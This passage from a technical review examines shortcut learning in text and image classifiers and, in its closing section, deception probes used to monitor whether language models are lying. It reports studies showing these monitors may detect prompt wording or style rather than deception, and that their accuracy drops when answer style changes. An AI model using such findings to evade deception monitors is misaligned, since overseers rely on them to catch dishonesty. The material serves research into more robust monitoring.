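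Unmatched lengths could also distort the estimated strengths. Some cues, such as complex sentences, may change the length of a passage whichever cue they are paired with. If classifiers partly learned length in every contest involving such a cue, its D values would be closer to zero and its estimated strength would move towards the average.

The researchers checked whether length predicted which cue won and got 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. This is good evidence that length does not determine which cue wins, but it does not show whether any classifier used length. Testing that would require long and short versions of all four cells, or a second round of training on passages of matched length. If the strengths stayed the same after retraining, length would be a minor concern.

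### Why probes and fine-tuned models follow different cues

An activation probe is trained on a language model's internal activations and leaves the model itself unchanged. The researchers' main probe used the average of the activations over a whole passage. A little geometry explains most of its behaviour. Suppose that a passage's average activation is a baseline m, plus or minus a vector u for language and plus or minus a vector v for code. The two training classes then have these means:

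Spanish code: m + u + v
English prose: m − u − v

A simple linear probe points along the difference between them, which is the direction u + v. Spanish prose has the mean m + u − v, so relative to the baseline its score is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The probe therefore follows whichever cue changes the activations more, and a cue's strength is proportional to the square of that change. Reversing the pairing of the cues gives the same result. The experimental results fit this account well, even for unusual cues such as leetspeak and a planted string of random characters.

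The results fit this account less well for fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The two rankings of the 37 cues had a rank correlation of 0.63. Marks added by a program, such as the planted strings, influenced fine-tuned models much more than their small effect on the average activations would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that a fine-tuned model learns to attend to a mark that occurs only once, and that averaging over the passage dilutes its effect. In support of this, the change in activations just before the model answers predicted its preferences better (rank correlation 0.85).

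Fine-tuned models were also easier to influence than the probe. Naming the intended cue in the prompt usually moved them towards it but barely moved the probe. Making the losing cue more intense moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 units of log-odds on average, compared with 0.22 for the probe. Even so, the stronger cue usually still won. One model, trained on emotional passages full of lies and flat, truthful ones, grouped a new flat passage with the truthful texts at log-odds of 5.6, a probability of over 99%, although every sentence in it was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides.

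Giving each cue a single strength is also too simple for some pairs. The fine-tuned model learned mood when happy passages were confident and sad ones hedged, but it learned confidence when the pairing was swapped. The researchers found no reliable explanation for these reversals, which occurred almost entirely with fine-tuning.

Before this experiment, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied whether a model's preferences among cues are predictable. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, they tested whether a model's use of a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract it and how much evidence the training data provide for it. The 2 × 2 grid makes the evidence for both cues equal, so any preference must come from the model, the training method or the way the passages present the cues. Because the preference may depend on the training method, a test on a probe is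 a poor substitute for a test on a fine-tuned model, even when both start from the same language model and passages.

### Planting cues in misinformation data

The grid can also show what happens when one of the cues is the property a developer cares about. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, planted cues in 16 datasets of true and false statements, news stories and social media posts. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite each text in several ways:

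- with positive or negative sentiment
- in a formal or informal tone
- in simple or complex words
- as a young or an elderly person
- as a man or a woman
- with one of three general prompts, which asked for a paraphrase, a more convincing version or a news item

In the sentiment test, for example, every false text in the training data might be positive and every true one negative, with the pairing reversed in the test data. The experiment was also run the other way round, and the results were averaged. A detector that follows only sentiment would get 0% right, one that guesses would get 50%, and one that ignores sentiment would do about as well as it does on ordinary data.

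| Planted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 3, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting prompt | 17.3% | 11.2% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% |
| Tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.6% |

These are averages over the 16 datasets. BERT and DeBERTa did far worse than guessing under the first four cues, so they had clearly learned to follow them. The reported accuracies are the best of five runs, so typical runs may have done even worse. Each of the two detectors was a small classifier trained on top of a frozen language model, and fully fine-tuned versions might behave differently. Three detectors designed to resist bias also fell to between 7% and 23%.

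The general prompts matter especially for synthetic data, where the prompt often differs between labels. Using one prompt for the true texts and another for the false ones was enough to create a very strong cue. The news-item prompt probably contributed a good deal to it, because it turned single sentences into whole articles with invented details.

The last column does not support Wan and colleagues' conclusion that prompted language models are robust to shortcuts. Llama 3 was not trained on the planted data, so it could not have learned that positive texts were false. It was also only slightly better than guessing to begin with.

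Age and gender had little effect, probably because the rewriting failed to convey them. Human judges could rarely tell which version was meant to come from a young person or a woman, but they almost always recognised the simpler wording.

Rewriting can also change whether a text is true. Three judges decided whether 200 pairs of texts described the same fact and were right 91.2% of the time on average. However, half of the pairs were unrelated texts, which are easy to tell apart. If the judges got all of those right, they recognised only about 82% of the other pairs as describing the same fact. Some rewrites may therefore have altered the facts, but too few to explain accuracies of 6 to 19%.

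### Where accuracy fell to zero

The paper's introduction reports that accuracy fell to 0% in the most challenging cases. The 0% scores the paper lists for individual detectors come from a related experiment with naturally occurring cues. For that experiment, Wan and colleagues used other classifiers to label existing texts by sentiment, style, topic and predictability, then chose training and test sets with opposite pairings of cue and class.

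The clearest cases of zero accuracy are on NQ-Misinfo, a set of true and false one-sentence answers to factual questions. BERT, DeBERTa and a third detector, CMTR, each got all 92 test texts wrong when the cue was style (subjective or neutral). But over 90% of the dataset's texts are neutral, so pairing neutral with false in training and with true in testing makes most of the training texts false and most of the test texts true. A detector that called everything false would get nearly all of the test texts wrong without using style.

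CMTR's other results support this explanation. It normally gets 57% on this dataset, but it got 100% on the same 92 texts after training on a random sample, which would be very unlikely unless nearly all of them had the same label. The trained detectors' other zeros with reversed cues come from test sets of only 9 to 11 texts. The planted cues avoid uneven labels because every text could receive either version of the cue, so the training and test sets could keep similar shares of true and false texts. With tone as the planted cue, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 0.5% on one dataset.

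### A misinformation detector that recognises sentiment

A reversed test set shows that a detector follows something associated with the planted cue, but it may be following a narrower feature than intended. For example, if Llama 3 begins its positive versions with "Wow, can you believe it?!", a detector could learn that phrase instead of sentiment.

Wan and colleagues therefore took a DeBERTa detector they had trained on the sentiment-injected data and tested it on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts from each of two ordinary sentiment datasets. The detector had never received sentiment labels, but training had raised its accuracy at recognising sentiment by up to 26.7%. If its accuracy started near 50%, it reached about 63% if that figure is a relative increase, or 77% if it is in percentage points.

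This is good evidence that the detector had learned something about sentiment in general, because these texts did not come from the same rewriting prompts. But neither figure would be high for a sentiment classifier, so part of what it learned may have been specific to Llama 3's wording. The same method could work for other suspected shortcuts. For example, a complaint filter that can sort unrelated texts by politeness has probably learned to detect politeness.

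### Comparing directions inside the model

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) looked for planted shortcuts in the activations. He fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on film reviews, with the negative ones in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. In another version, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used a natural cue, the word overlap between the two sentences of an inference pair.

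At each layer, one probe learned to recognise the correct label and another the shortcut. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, the measure is

CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (|w_c| |w_s|).

Correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE) is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh expected a shortcut to do more harm when the directions were closer together.

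| 99% of training texts follow the cue | Model | Final CDRE | Accuracy without the cue's help | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 0.28 | 69.6% | 30.2 points |
| Capitals | Gemma | 0.23 | 61.2% | 37.4 points |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 0.007 | 86.0% | 14.0 points |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 0.009 | 88.2% | 11.5 points |

Capitals had the higher CDRE and did more harm, as expected. But Llama still lost 14 points from the speaker prefix, even though the prefix's CDRE was almost zero. The same model lost 15 points from word overlap, which Singh counts as a harmful shortcut, while describing the speaker prefix as comparatively mild.

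This can happen because a classifier can add up evidence from two perpendicular directions, so a cue can change its score even when CDRE is zero. In the calculation for language and code, the angle between u and v did not affect which cue the classifier followed. CDRE compares two probes that the researcher trained separately, on as few as 100 texts in the film-review experiments, and does not involve the direction the classifier itself uses to make its decision. Edits give stronger evidence because the researcher changes the cue and measures the classifier's actual output. Testing the speaker prefix would only require swapping "Speaker 1:" and "Speaker 2:" and checking whether the label changed.

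Singh also added a penalty during training to keep the two directions apart. The penalty raised accuracy without help from the cue when the cue was capitals or word overlap, but not when it was the speaker prefix. The gain was exactly 10.0 points for both cues in both models. Four identical gains would be a surprising coincidence, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

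### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

A planted cue usually appears in every text of one class and in none of the other. Natural artefacts tend to have exceptions, which can strongly affect which cue a classifier follows. In the August 2026 experiment, the researchers added one of the two test cells to the training data, labelled by the weaker cue. The classifier then labelled the remaining cell by that cue in 69% of pairs. When the researchers added fewer counterexamples, their number mattered more than their share of the data. The strengths therefore describe which cue a classifier prefers when the training data favour neither, which is rare in natural data.

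Moderately strong artefacts can still reduce accuracy. In Singh's experiments with capitals, Llama was already 14.4 points less accurate without the cue's help when 90% of the training texts followed it. Wan and colleagues found that natural cues had very uneven effects. Reversing the pairing of predictability with the label cut DeBERTa's accuracy on one set of celebrity news from 79.1% to 25.6%, while doing the same for topic on another news dataset left it at 98.7%. Those test sets had only 43 and 77 texts, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

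Planted cues are also easier to recognise than many natural ones. Human judges agreed almost perfectly about which texts used simple words, and that cue nearly always determined the detectors' answers. A generator's habits may instead appear as slight differences across tone, rhythm and choice of detail. A developer who plants one obvious cue learns little about whether a test would detect those differences. A more demanding check would plant cues of several strengths, including some that people cannot notice, and find the weakest one that the test still detects.

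Most of these experiments also tested one planted cue at a time or set two against each other. When the feature-strength researchers extended their experiment to six correlated cues, the cue preferences of probes and fine-tuned models matched less closely, and the ranking from pairwise tests did not carry over straightforwardly. Synthetic datasets can easily contain that many cues.

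## Why several shortcuts coexist, and why removing one can cause new errors

A classifier can use several cues in its training data at once. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a simple model of a classifier that uses all of them and shows that removing one shortcut can turn correct decisions into errors.

The model has one core feature and any number of shortcuts. In each text, every feature points either to the correct label or to the wrong one. If a feature points to the correct label in a share u of the training texts, its weight is

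λ(u) = log(u / (1 − u)).

The classifier adds the weights of the features that point to the correct label and subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one. The result, called the margin, is the log-odds the classifier gives the correct label, so its decision is right when the margin is above zero. The model assumes that the two labels are equally common and that the features vary independently among texts with the same label. Naive Bayes makes the same independence assumption, which is why the earlier calculation for "swimming" and "pool" also added log-odds.

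In a constructed example, a complaint filter uses three features. The core feature is the presence of a grievance, which matches the label in only 80% of the training texts because the generator did not always write what the prompt requested. Length (shortcut A) matches the label in 90% of the texts, and a stock phrase (shortcut B) matches it in 85%. The weights are 1.39 for the grievance, 2.20 for length and 1.73 for the phrase. For a long complaint with a grievance and the phrase, they add up to a margin of 5.32, or a probability of 99.5%.

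Shortening this complaint lowers the margin to 0.92 (72%), and removing the phrase lowers it to 1.85 (86%). The filter still classifies the text as a complaint after either edit, but making both edits lowers the margin to −2.55 (7%) and reverses the decision. On texts like this one, each single edit has a flip rate of zero, even though shortening shifts the score by 4.39 log-odds and removing the phrase shifts it by 3.47.

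All three features agree in about 62% of the training texts, and a single edit never changes the decision in those texts. An edit can change the decision in the remaining texts, and reversing the length cue would flip 29% of decisions over the whole training set. The flip rate from a random sample would therefore reveal the shortcut here, but it would be much less informative for very regular data. If each feature matched the label 99% of the time, the flip rate for length would be about 2%.

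### Why training keeps several cues

Logistic regression and most neural classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The average penalty is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the true frequencies. Among training texts that contain a grievance, long ones are labelled as complaints more often than short ones, so a classifier that ignored length would give the long ones too low a probability. The same applies to the phrase. Training therefore keeps every cue that adds information, with a weight that reflects its reliability. In the example, a classifier using only the grievance would label 80% of the training texts correctly, while one using all three features labels 94% correctly.

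This explanation depends on the core feature being imperfect. If it matched the label every time, the shortcuts would add no information, but training could still give them weight. After a linear classifier gets every training text right, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) keeps adjusting the weights and moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training text. If the core feature and two shortcuts all match the label every time and all have size 1, a boundary that uses only the core feature is a distance of 1 from the nearest text, while one that weights all three equally is √3, or about 1.73, away.

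In this setting, a feature's contribution to the margin depends on the square of its numerical size, not on its reliability. In one of Alavi's examples, a core feature that is always correct contributes 1 and each of two shortcuts contributes 0.8. The margin is 2.6 when all three agree, 1.0 when one shortcut is wrong and −0.6 when both are, so the two shortcuts together can override the core feature. Both shortcuts are correct in every training text, so no single edit to those texts changes a decision, and the flip rate is zero.

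The independence assumption is the least realistic part of the model. A generator may use the stock phrase mainly in its long messages. If the phrase appeared in all the long messages and nowhere else, length and phrase would provide the same evidence. The data would then determine their combined weight, 2.20, but not how the classifier divides it between them. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to cues that overlap heavily.

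### Removing one shortcut

In Alavi's model, a developer removes a shortcut by retraining on texts edited to set the cue at random. The cue then matches the label half the time, so its weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The table gives the margins in the constructed example for texts in which the grievance matches the label.

| Shortcuts that mislead | None removed | Length removed | Phrase removed | Both removed |
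|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.32 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Length only | 0.92 | 3.12 | −0.81 | 1.39 |
| Phrase only | 1.85 | −0.35 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Both | −2.55 | −0.35 | −0.81 | 1.39 |

Removing length alone makes the filter wrong whenever the phrase misleads, because the phrase outweighs the grievance and length no longer helps to offset it. Removing the phrase alone causes the same problem with length. When both are removed, the filter classifies every group correctly.

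Alavi gives the exact condition for such an error. Let M be a group's margin and s the weight of the shortcut that the developer removes. If the shortcut points to the correct label in that group, removing it turns a right decision into a wrong one exactly when

0 < M ≤ s.

For texts with only a misleading phrase, M is 1.85 and the weight of length is 2.20, so the condition holds.

The phrase has the same weight in the filter, 1.73, before and after length is removed. Reversing the phrase lowers the margin by 3.47 in both cases, but on texts where all the features had agreed, the flip rate rises from 0 to 100% once length is gone. A rise in errors or flips after a fix therefore doesn't by itself show that the fix strengthened another shortcut. To check that, a tester would need to compare the score shifts in log-odds before and after the fix.

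### The Whac-A-Mole effect on images

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They worked only with images. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and a network must classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training pictures.

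Besides ordinary training, Li and colleagues tried group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors. It needs group labels, which they supplied for the background, the object or both.

| Training | Accuracy on the training mixture | Change when the background misleads | Change when the object misleads | Change when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 | −69.2 |
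| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With ordinary training, the network loses far more accuracy when both cues mislead than the two separate losses would suggest. Adding those losses in percentage points gives an expected accuracy of about 71%, but the actual accuracy was 28%. Adding the effects in log-odds gives roughly 20%, which is much closer and fits Alavi's model reasonably well.

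Group DRO with background labels reduced the accuracy loss from a misleading background but more than doubled the loss from a misleading object. Using object labels had the opposite effect. Alavi rebuilt the dataset and found a similar trade-off with JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that an early version of the model got wrong. JTT cut the background loss from 8.3 to 1.2 points but raised the object loss from 10.1 to 16.4.

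Li and colleagues describe this as amplified reliance on the other shortcut. Their accuracy figures could also result from the loss of a helpful cue, as in the complaint filter. Some methods may well have both effects, since giving extra weight to pictures with an unusual background also changes how often the network is trained on each object.

Their evidence from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is weaker. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training with restyled pictures, meant to reduce reliance on texture, adding the watermark raised accuracy by 36 points. ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

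### How much coverage is enough

Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the available edits change. Alavi proves that the worst group's margin is

core weight − sum of the uncovered shortcuts' weights.

The worst group is the one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, so covering another shortcut always raises that group's margin. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, even though individual groups can lose accuracy.

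This guarantee does not prevent new errors. In the complaint filter, covering length raises the worst margin from −2.55 to −0.35, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero and the filter starts to misclassify a second group, the texts in which only the phrase misleads. These are nine times as common as the texts in which both shortcuts mislead. Overall accuracy on the training mixture falls from 94% to 85%, and accuracy does not improve in any group where the grievance matches the label. Covering both shortcuts lowers overall accuracy further, to 80%, but the filter is then right whenever the grievance matches the label.

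It is not always necessary to cover every shortcut, because the classifier gets every group right if the core weight exceeds the combined weight of the uncovered shortcuts. If the phrase matched the label only 75% of the time, its weight would be 1.10, and covering length alone would be enough because the core weight of 1.39 would exceed it by 0.29. Covering the shortcuts with the largest weights first requires the fewest kinds of edit.

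These results also assume that the developer edits every training text. If the developer randomised length in only half of them, length would still match the label 70% of the time and keep a weight of 0.85. The classifier would still get texts with a misleading phrase right, with a margin of 0.50, but it would still get those with two misleading shortcuts wrong, with a margin of −1.20. Partial editing can therefore prevent the new errors, because the classifier still relies partly on length.

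### When the validator makes mistakes

A validator sometimes accepts an edit that changed the correct label. If an editor shortens a complaint and deletes its grievance, the developer may train on the result as a complaint, which teaches the filter that grievances matter less. Let p be the share of training texts in which the core feature matches the label, and δ the share of accepted edits that reversed the core feature. Every group stays right only if δ is below

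δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),

where R is the combined weight of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)) converts it back to a probability.

Take the version of the example in which the phrase matches the label 75% of the time and the edits cover length. With one uncovered shortcut, σ(R) is simply that shortcut's reliability:

δ* = (0.80 − 0.75) / (2 × 0.80 − 1) = 0.083.

At that error rate, the grievance matches the label in only 75% of the edited texts, so it no longer outweighs the phrase. The validator can make at most about one such mistake in twelve accepted edits. For comparison, the strict reviewer of Ravuru and Srivastava's inference edits rejected five out of 50, though those edits were for testing and the failures were borderline. If the edits cover both shortcuts, the tolerable error rate rises to 50%. With the original phrase, which matches the label 85% of the time,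 no error rate is low enough if the edits cover only length. Even with a perfect validator, the classifier would still misclassify both groups in which the phrase is misleading.

The maximum-margin setting can be far less tolerant of bad edits. If the uncovered shortcuts match the label in every training text, a single bad edit can make the classifier give the core feature no weight. The bad text has the wrong core feature for its label but the right uncovered shortcuts, so a rule based only on those shortcuts fits every text, including the bad one. This happens only if the data also contain a genuine edit with the opposite pattern of covered cues, which a large dataset normally will. One genuine text with a misleading uncovered shortcut is enough to give the core feature some weight again. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also restores some tolerance.

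Unequal classes reduce the tolerance further. If only 20% of the training texts were complaints, each complaint would start with a disadvantage of 1.39, which equals the weight of the grievance. The filter would then have no margin left for complaints, even with both shortcuts gone.

### Simulations and image networks

Alavi first tested the theory on simulated data that followed the model's assumptions, with three or five shortcuts. The additive rule disagreed with the fitted classifiers in 0.39% of 7,680 cases, all of them near-ties, and the validator's actual tolerance was always within 0.01 of the formula. With perfectly regular data, one bad edit among 1,000 texts reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. These results confirm the algebra and show that it holds for finite samples, but they don't establish that real classifiers behave this way.

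The tests on neural networks are more informative. In one, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 possible combinations of covered shortcuts and measured accuracy separately for every pattern of misleading cues.

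Without edits, accuracy was 99.2% on ordinary pictures and 0% in the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 73.0%. Covering one more shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut had been improving accuracy in a group where another shortcut was still misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. The effects were close to additive: the effects of single cues almost perfectly predicted accuracy when several cues were misleading (R² = 0.996).

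Two predictions held less well. In groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered, covering more shortcuts should not have reduced accuracy, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to pictures in which the network could not recognise the animal and had relied on the remaining shortcuts to answer correctly. Validator errors reduced accuracy gradually, whereas the linear model predicted a sharp threshold.

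The effect was smaller on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

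Here partial coverage made the validator's errors harmful. With only the background covered, 5% of bad edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% for this case and 50% for full coverage. After seeing that these were too high, Alavi derived the correction for unequal classes, which lowers them to 3% and 21%. The corrected values match the results, but the formula was adjusted to fit this experiment, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

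Only one experiment in the body of the paper uses text. Alavi trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap. Training on 12 kinds of rewriting raised the score from 59.0% to 64.7%, slightly more than training on a selected subset (62.3 to 62.8%). This suggests broad coverage helps, but the overall score does not show whether covering one textual cue made the models worse on texts with another misleading cue. The evidence for this predicted effect comes from images, where an experimenter can replace the background behind a bird without changing the bird, whereas few edits to a text change only one feature.

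A single author produced all the runs and used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The additive rule is simple enough to check by hand, but the experimental results need independent replication.

### PEEL and when to stop looking

Alavi also turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), which starts with a list of candidate edits. In each round, a validator filters the edited examples, and the tester measures the average absolute change in log-odds for each kind of edit. An audit follows for candidates that change the log-odds more than placebo edits do. The developer drops a candidate if the audit can't rule out that more than 15% of its accepted edits changed the correct label. The developer then retrains on the remaining edits and repeats with the new classifier.

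The audit is needed because an edit that changes the core feature also moves the score. In the bird experiment, one candidate replaced the bird with a bird of the other class but kept the old label. It passed the score test, but the audit then found all 50 sampled edits bad. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

PEEL uses a score test, stopping when no remaining candidate moves the score more than a placebo. In the linear model, this happens only after the edits cover every listed shortcut that the classifier uses, which may be more than necessary. A flip test, which requires less work, would stop when no edit reverses a decision. In the logistic setting, the flip test is ideal because it stops as soon as coverage is sufficient. In the maximum-margin setting, it can stop before covering anything, as in Alavi's example with contributions of 1, 0.8 and 0.8. This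 also happened with real networks when Alavi gave the cat-and-dog pictures eight shortcuts. The flip test found none of them in three of five runs, while the score test found all eight.

The score test needs a placebo of the same kind as the real edit. In a variant of PEEL that finds its own candidates, Alavi first used slight changes in brightness and sharpness as placebos, and the test confirmed 9 of 28 shortcuts that earlier rounds had removed. With a matching placebo, such as replacing one land background with another, the test confirmed none of them. Alavi added this placebo after seeing the first results, but no final selection of edits changed.

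An edit also has to change the cue it targets. When Alavi replaced exact background swaps with edits by an image generator, only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type. Worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs with two shortcuts was 78.9% with the generated edits, compared with 98.0% with exact swaps. The generated edits almost always left the bird intact, so a validator that checked only the label would have approved many edits that didn't change the background type.

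### When one feature keeps a network from learning another

In the additive model, each cue keeps its weight regardless of which other cues are present. Other research describes networks that learn one easy feature and ignore the rest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this on artificial data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. For the one simple feature, all low values belonged to one class and all high values to the other. For the complex features, the class alternated across five or seven bands of values.

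To find out which features the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature across examples, which breaks its link with the label and leaves everything else in place. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' scores to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones left the scores essentially unchanged, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. New networks trained without the simple feature, on the same number of examples, learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

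They found the same pattern in pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles when trained on those alone. In another test on artificial data, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, but the networks still ignored complex features that would have allowed 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, where features are relatively easy to define.

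A second explanation is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With cross-entropy, the strength of an example's influence on training is one minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label, so it falls from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Once an easy feature lets the network classify an example confidently, the example contributes little to learning anything else.

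*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a two-class task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked, for very wide networks whose weights barely move from their starting values. The theorem shows that the weaker feature's effect shrinks, but not that it disappears. The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores so that the network does not become confident too early. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that spectral decoupling reduced the drop in accuracy caused by two misleading cues from 69.2 to 36.1 points and the drop caused by a misleading object from 11.2 to 3.6, but barely affected the drop caused by a misleading background.

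The two accounts apply to different conditions. Alavi's linear classifier receives each feature as a ready-made number, so no feature is harder to learn than another. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, some features were much harder to learn than others. UrbanCars lies in between. The network learned the background first but went on to learn the object too. After one pass through the training data, its answers on a balanced test set matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After a second pass, they matched the background 71.2% of the time and the object more than 70%.

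Length, punctuation and stock phrases are all easy for a text classifier to detect, so it probably uses several of them together, as BERT did with shared words, negation and length in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests. The core feature is usually harder to detect and more likely to go unlearned, as seems to have happened in the cat-and-dog network. When Alavi used the edits to retrain only that network's last layer, worst-group accuracy reached just 19.0%, compared with 71.3% after retraining the whole network. For the bird photographs, where the network had already been trained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%. Most text classifiers also start from a pretrained model, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the best way to mitigate shortcuts in that setting as unclear.

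### Shortcuts in use now and shortcuts learned later

A second shortcut can therefore cause errors after a fix for two reasons. The classifier may have used both shortcuts all along, or the second may have been latent, that is, unused until the developer removed the first and retrained. *Navigating Shortcuts* warns of the latent case, in which removing known shortcuts leads a model to exploit unknown ones. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites Li and colleagues for the claim that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others, and lists measuring this mutual influence as future work.

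The two cases give different results in an intervention test. The hypothetical figures below show how much the log-odds fall when a tester reverses a cue in texts where all the features agree.

| Classifier | Length reversed | Phrase reversed | Both reversed | Phrase reversed, after removing length and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses length and phrase together | 4.39 | 3.47 | 7.86 | 3.47 |
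| Uses length, phrase latent | 4.39 | 0 | 4.39 | 3.47 |

If the classifier already uses both length and the phrase, editing the phrase shifts the score from the start, and that shift stays the same after the fix. If the phrase is latent, editing it initially has no effect beyond the placebo's, and editing both cues has the same effect as editing length alone. Editing the phrase then shifts the score only in the retrained classifier. Gradient starvation would produce intermediate cases, in which a small shift grows after retraining.

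No edit can reveal a latent shortcut in the current classifier, because the classifier does not use it yet. A developer can detect the artefact in the data with a surface-feature classifier. To find out whether the artefact would become a shortcut, the developer can randomise length in the training texts, train a trial model on them and check whether editing the phrase changes that model's predictions.

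A zero shift for the phrase can also mean that length alone keeps the score high, as in the single-target edits discussed earlier. If either cue is enough, editing only length would also leave the score unchanged, even in log-odds, but removing the phrase from complaints that are already short would lower it sharply. If the phrase is latent, removing it from those short complaints would have no effect.

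## Deception probes trained on synthetic examples: what remains after a style fix

A deception probe is an activation probe that estimates whether a language model is deceiving someone. A high-stakes probe estimates whether a mistake in a conversation could cause serious harm. Developers want to use these probes as monitors because they take very little compute to run.

Real training examples are rare because models seldom deceive anyone unprompted. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) therefore used deception games, instructions, pressure and disreputable personas to obtain lies for their FIBS dataset of 163,016 transcripts. Even asking for deception can fail. Kumar (*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 2026) tried up to 2,000 questions on each of four models and found at most one per model that it answered correctly when honest and wrongly when told to underperform.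 According to Checkervarty (*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, 2026), the standard solution is to have a language model write the training conversations.

### What differs within a training pair

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) print an example pair for each kind of probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In the deception pair, both texts contain the same unfinished true statement about Pluto. They differ only in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), which describes an honest assistant in one text and a deceptive assistant in the other. The probe reads only the activations for the statement, but those still carry information about the prompt, because a language model's activations at each word depend on all the preceding text. The probe may therefore learn to detect an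 intention to deceive, or only a trace of the word "deceptive".

GPT-4o wrote the high-stakes pairs. In the printed example, one user wants ideas for a popular park, while the other wants help assessing whether a dam will fail and says the matter is urgent and lives are at stake. The two messages differ in topic and tone as well as stakes. A tester could check whether the probe responds to tone by giving it an urgent message about the park and a calm one about the dam.

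### Changing the style of the answers

Kumar tested deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to give a deliberately false answer. Because the model wrote both answers, they could also differ in style, such as length or hedging. For each model, Kumar trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token of the answer. All four probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out answers.

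A classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored about 0.48 to 0.56, but this low score is weak evidence that the styles matched. Kumar appears to have split the answers at random without keeping pairs together, so memorised topic words may have lowered the score, as memorisation may have done for Xin's code answers.

As an intervention, Kumar had the models write new answers in eight styles, such as formal or poetic, with 200 honest and 200 false answers in each. Kumar requested the same styles for both classes, so style gave no information about the label.

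| Model | AUC without a style change | Mean AUC over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 |
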